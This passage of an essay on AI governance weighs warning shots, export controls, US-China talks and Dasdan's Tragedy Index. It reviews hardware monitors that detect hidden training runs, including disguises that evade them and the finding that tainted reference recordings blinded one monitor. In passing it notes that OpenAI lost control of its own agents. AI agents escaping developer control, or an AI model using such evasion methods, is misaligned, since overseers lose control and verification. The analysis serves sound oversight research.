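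How much warning people get depends on what share of serious accidents are beyond repair. If the share were one in five, there would be a 51% chance of at least three repairable accidents before the first irreparable one. If it were one in two, the chance would be 12.5%. The share will probably rise as AI becomes more capable, so most warnings may come from systems much weaker than the ones people fear. Accidents that people contained are also limited evidence about accidents they could not contain.

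Developers may also learn too little from a warning. OpenAI paused for only a few weeks after losing control of its own agents. But the claim that AI allows no learning is too strong, because the July attack changed companies' behaviour more than years of argument about hypothetical disasters had.

### A technology that pays at every step

Unlike a nuclear warhead, AI brings in money throughout its development, and each improvement may also help the armed forces. Dasdan argues that these commercial and military motives reinforce each other. Companies would still compete if governments ended their military rivalry, and governments might still want better weapons even if companies agreed to slow down.

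It is also hard to allow peaceful AI while banning the dangerous kind. Nuclear inspectors can look for signs of weapons work by measuring how enriched a country's uranium is, because power stations need much less enrichment than bombs. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that AI has no such dividing line. A system that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

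Dasdan concludes that stopping military AI would mean stopping economic AI as well. That may be true of a complete ban, but a slowdown could leave most existing uses of AI unaffected. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move computing power away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, this research's share of computing power falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. A weapons laboratory could not make the same shift because it has no customers.

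AI's usefulness therefore increases the sacrifice a halt would require but could reduce the sacrifice a slowdown would require. A slowdown would be more like a catch limit than disarmament. It would restrain development somewhat imperfectly, since customers' payments can fund later research and companies can train new models on what customers do. Dean and Larsen count training on customer activity separately for that reason.

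### How AI measures up against the conditions for restraint

Rivals in earlier cases held back more easily when there were few of them, newcomers stayed out, cheating was visible and had serious consequences for the cheater, and everyone saw the same danger. AI has few rivals at the frontier, where six companies signed the White House accord and only a few firms can make the most advanced chips. Amodei, however, writes of a "sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI. The number of rivals depends on how powerful a system must be for an agreement to cover it.

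Keeping newcomers out of AI is harder. Dasdan describes the barriers to entry as low, though he also says that frontier development costs hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a fishing boat. But the cost of matching an older model keeps falling. If a system cost $1 billion to build and the cost fell by two-thirds a year, a newcomer could build one for about $37 million three years later. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download and cannot take back the copies. A limit on the leading companies might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few years, which would help mainly if governments used the time to prepare.

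Chips are easier to control than software, but some still get past the controls. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has since released a model, Kimi K3, that almost matched its leading American rivals. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. China's government has disputed the allegations. American lawmakers say Chinese companies also get around the controls by renting computing power abroad.

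A House committee has approved a bill that would require exported chips to have location tracking, and senators have added a version to their annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. Tracking would help find smuggled chips, but it would not show who is renting a chip or what for.

There is no agreed penalty for developing AI too quickly, and American companies might even be penalized under competition law for agreeing to slow down.

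The United States and China have begun to discuss the danger. When Trump and Xi met in September 2026, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" alongside the planned incident hotline. China's account said that "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares these steps to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. The new dialogue and hotline may prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war, but they include no way to check or punish either country.

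### Could inspectors check a limit on computing?

Inspectors would need to know where the AI chips are, whether any are being used for a forbidden training run, and whether companies' safety tests are genuine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats these as separate problems, and researchers have made more progress on some than on others.

**Finding the chips.** Large data centres would be hard to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects that inspectors would know about nearly all of them under an agreement but might miss small secret ones, where researchers could develop and use better training methods. Inspectors could start visiting known sites using existing technology, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but visits take a lot of staff and leave sites unchecked in between.

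One way to check what AI chips are doing is to measure their current, which follows different patterns when they train a model and when they answer users' questions. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and took 930 five-second recordings. Their software told training, answering and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the step in which the chip updates the model.

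They then tried four ways of disguising training. The software caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even when the disguise was new to it. The fourth changes only a small part of the model and hides the updates among ordinary answers. The software caught it 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheat would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long to do the same training.

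Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that recorded the supply current during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary answers, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The monitor's weakness is the reference recordings that set its alarm level. In one trial, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings. The monitor then completely missed one type of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to be sure that a company was behaving honestly while they made the recordings.

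Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's AI model was tiny by current standards. At Kimpson's rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, though that rate is based on one alarm, which is too few to estimate it well. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run uses thousands of chips together.

Another approach is to record the data that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would keep a digital fingerprint of all this traffic, so that the operator could later show that the traffic matched its declared work. The design is only an outline so far, and it would not find undeclared data centres.

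**Checking companies' own reports.** Dean and Larsen want auditors to check how each company divides its computing power. They say their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 20% for capability research might be using 26%, nearly a third more.

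Baker and colleagues identify six largely separate ways to check compliance, including chip security features, outside sensors and whistleblowers. Governments could start using whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies with little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers improve them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that practical arrangements would need more research and testing.

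Inspectors could probably enforce a limit on very large training runs sooner than a limit on AI research in general. A monitor that reacts in three seconds is much faster than a treaty needs. Finding undeclared chips before a secret project gains a lasting lead is the harder problem.

### Putting the cases on one scale

Dasdan uses a "Tragedy Index" to try to measure how hard such problems are to solve. He rates each of his five conditions for a collective-action failure as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000). He then multiplies the five ratings and takes the fifth root.

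| Condition | Commons | Nuclear rivalry | AGI or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and variety of actors | Medium | Low | High |
| Harm to others | Medium | Extreme | High |
| Pressure to go ahead | Medium | High | Extreme |
| Loss to the group | Medium | Extreme | Extreme |
| Difficulty of enforcement | Medium | High | Extreme |
| **Index** | **100** | **1,000** | **3,981** |

Dasdan says that AI is orders of magnitude harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons, but his scores for the two differ only by a factor of four. That gap also depends on his rating scale, which he calls "somewhat arbitrary". If each step from low to extreme doubled the rating instead of multiplying it by ten, AI's score would be only about 1.5 times the nuclear one.

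The order of the cases depends on Dasdan's own ratings. If AI scored low for the number of actors, as nuclear weapons do, and high instead of extreme for enforcement, AI and nuclear weapons would tie at 1,000. Both changes are defensible, because only a few companies work at the frontier and the experiments with power sensors cast doubt on his claim that AI development is "fundamentally unverifiable". Someone who expected AI to spread quickly could reasonably keep his ratings.

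Dasdan's arithmetic also contains a mistake. He scores today's AI competition at about 1,000, level with nuclear weapons and climate change, but the ratings he gives it work out to about 1,585.

Dasdan says the index is useful for comparing problems rather than measuring them precisely, but it hides important differences. Törbel's pasture and the northern cod fishery are both commons, yet the pasture lasted for centuries and the cod collapsed. Bank runs score 1,000, the same as nuclear rivalry, although he notes that deposit insurance solved the problem for insured savings.

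The index also falls to zero if any one of Dasdan's five conditions is absent. One of them is a dominant strategy, which a stag hunt lacks. In the race model, raising the risk of losing control from 5% to 20% turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The index would then drop to zero even though AI had become more dangerous and two governments that distrusted each other could still end up racing.
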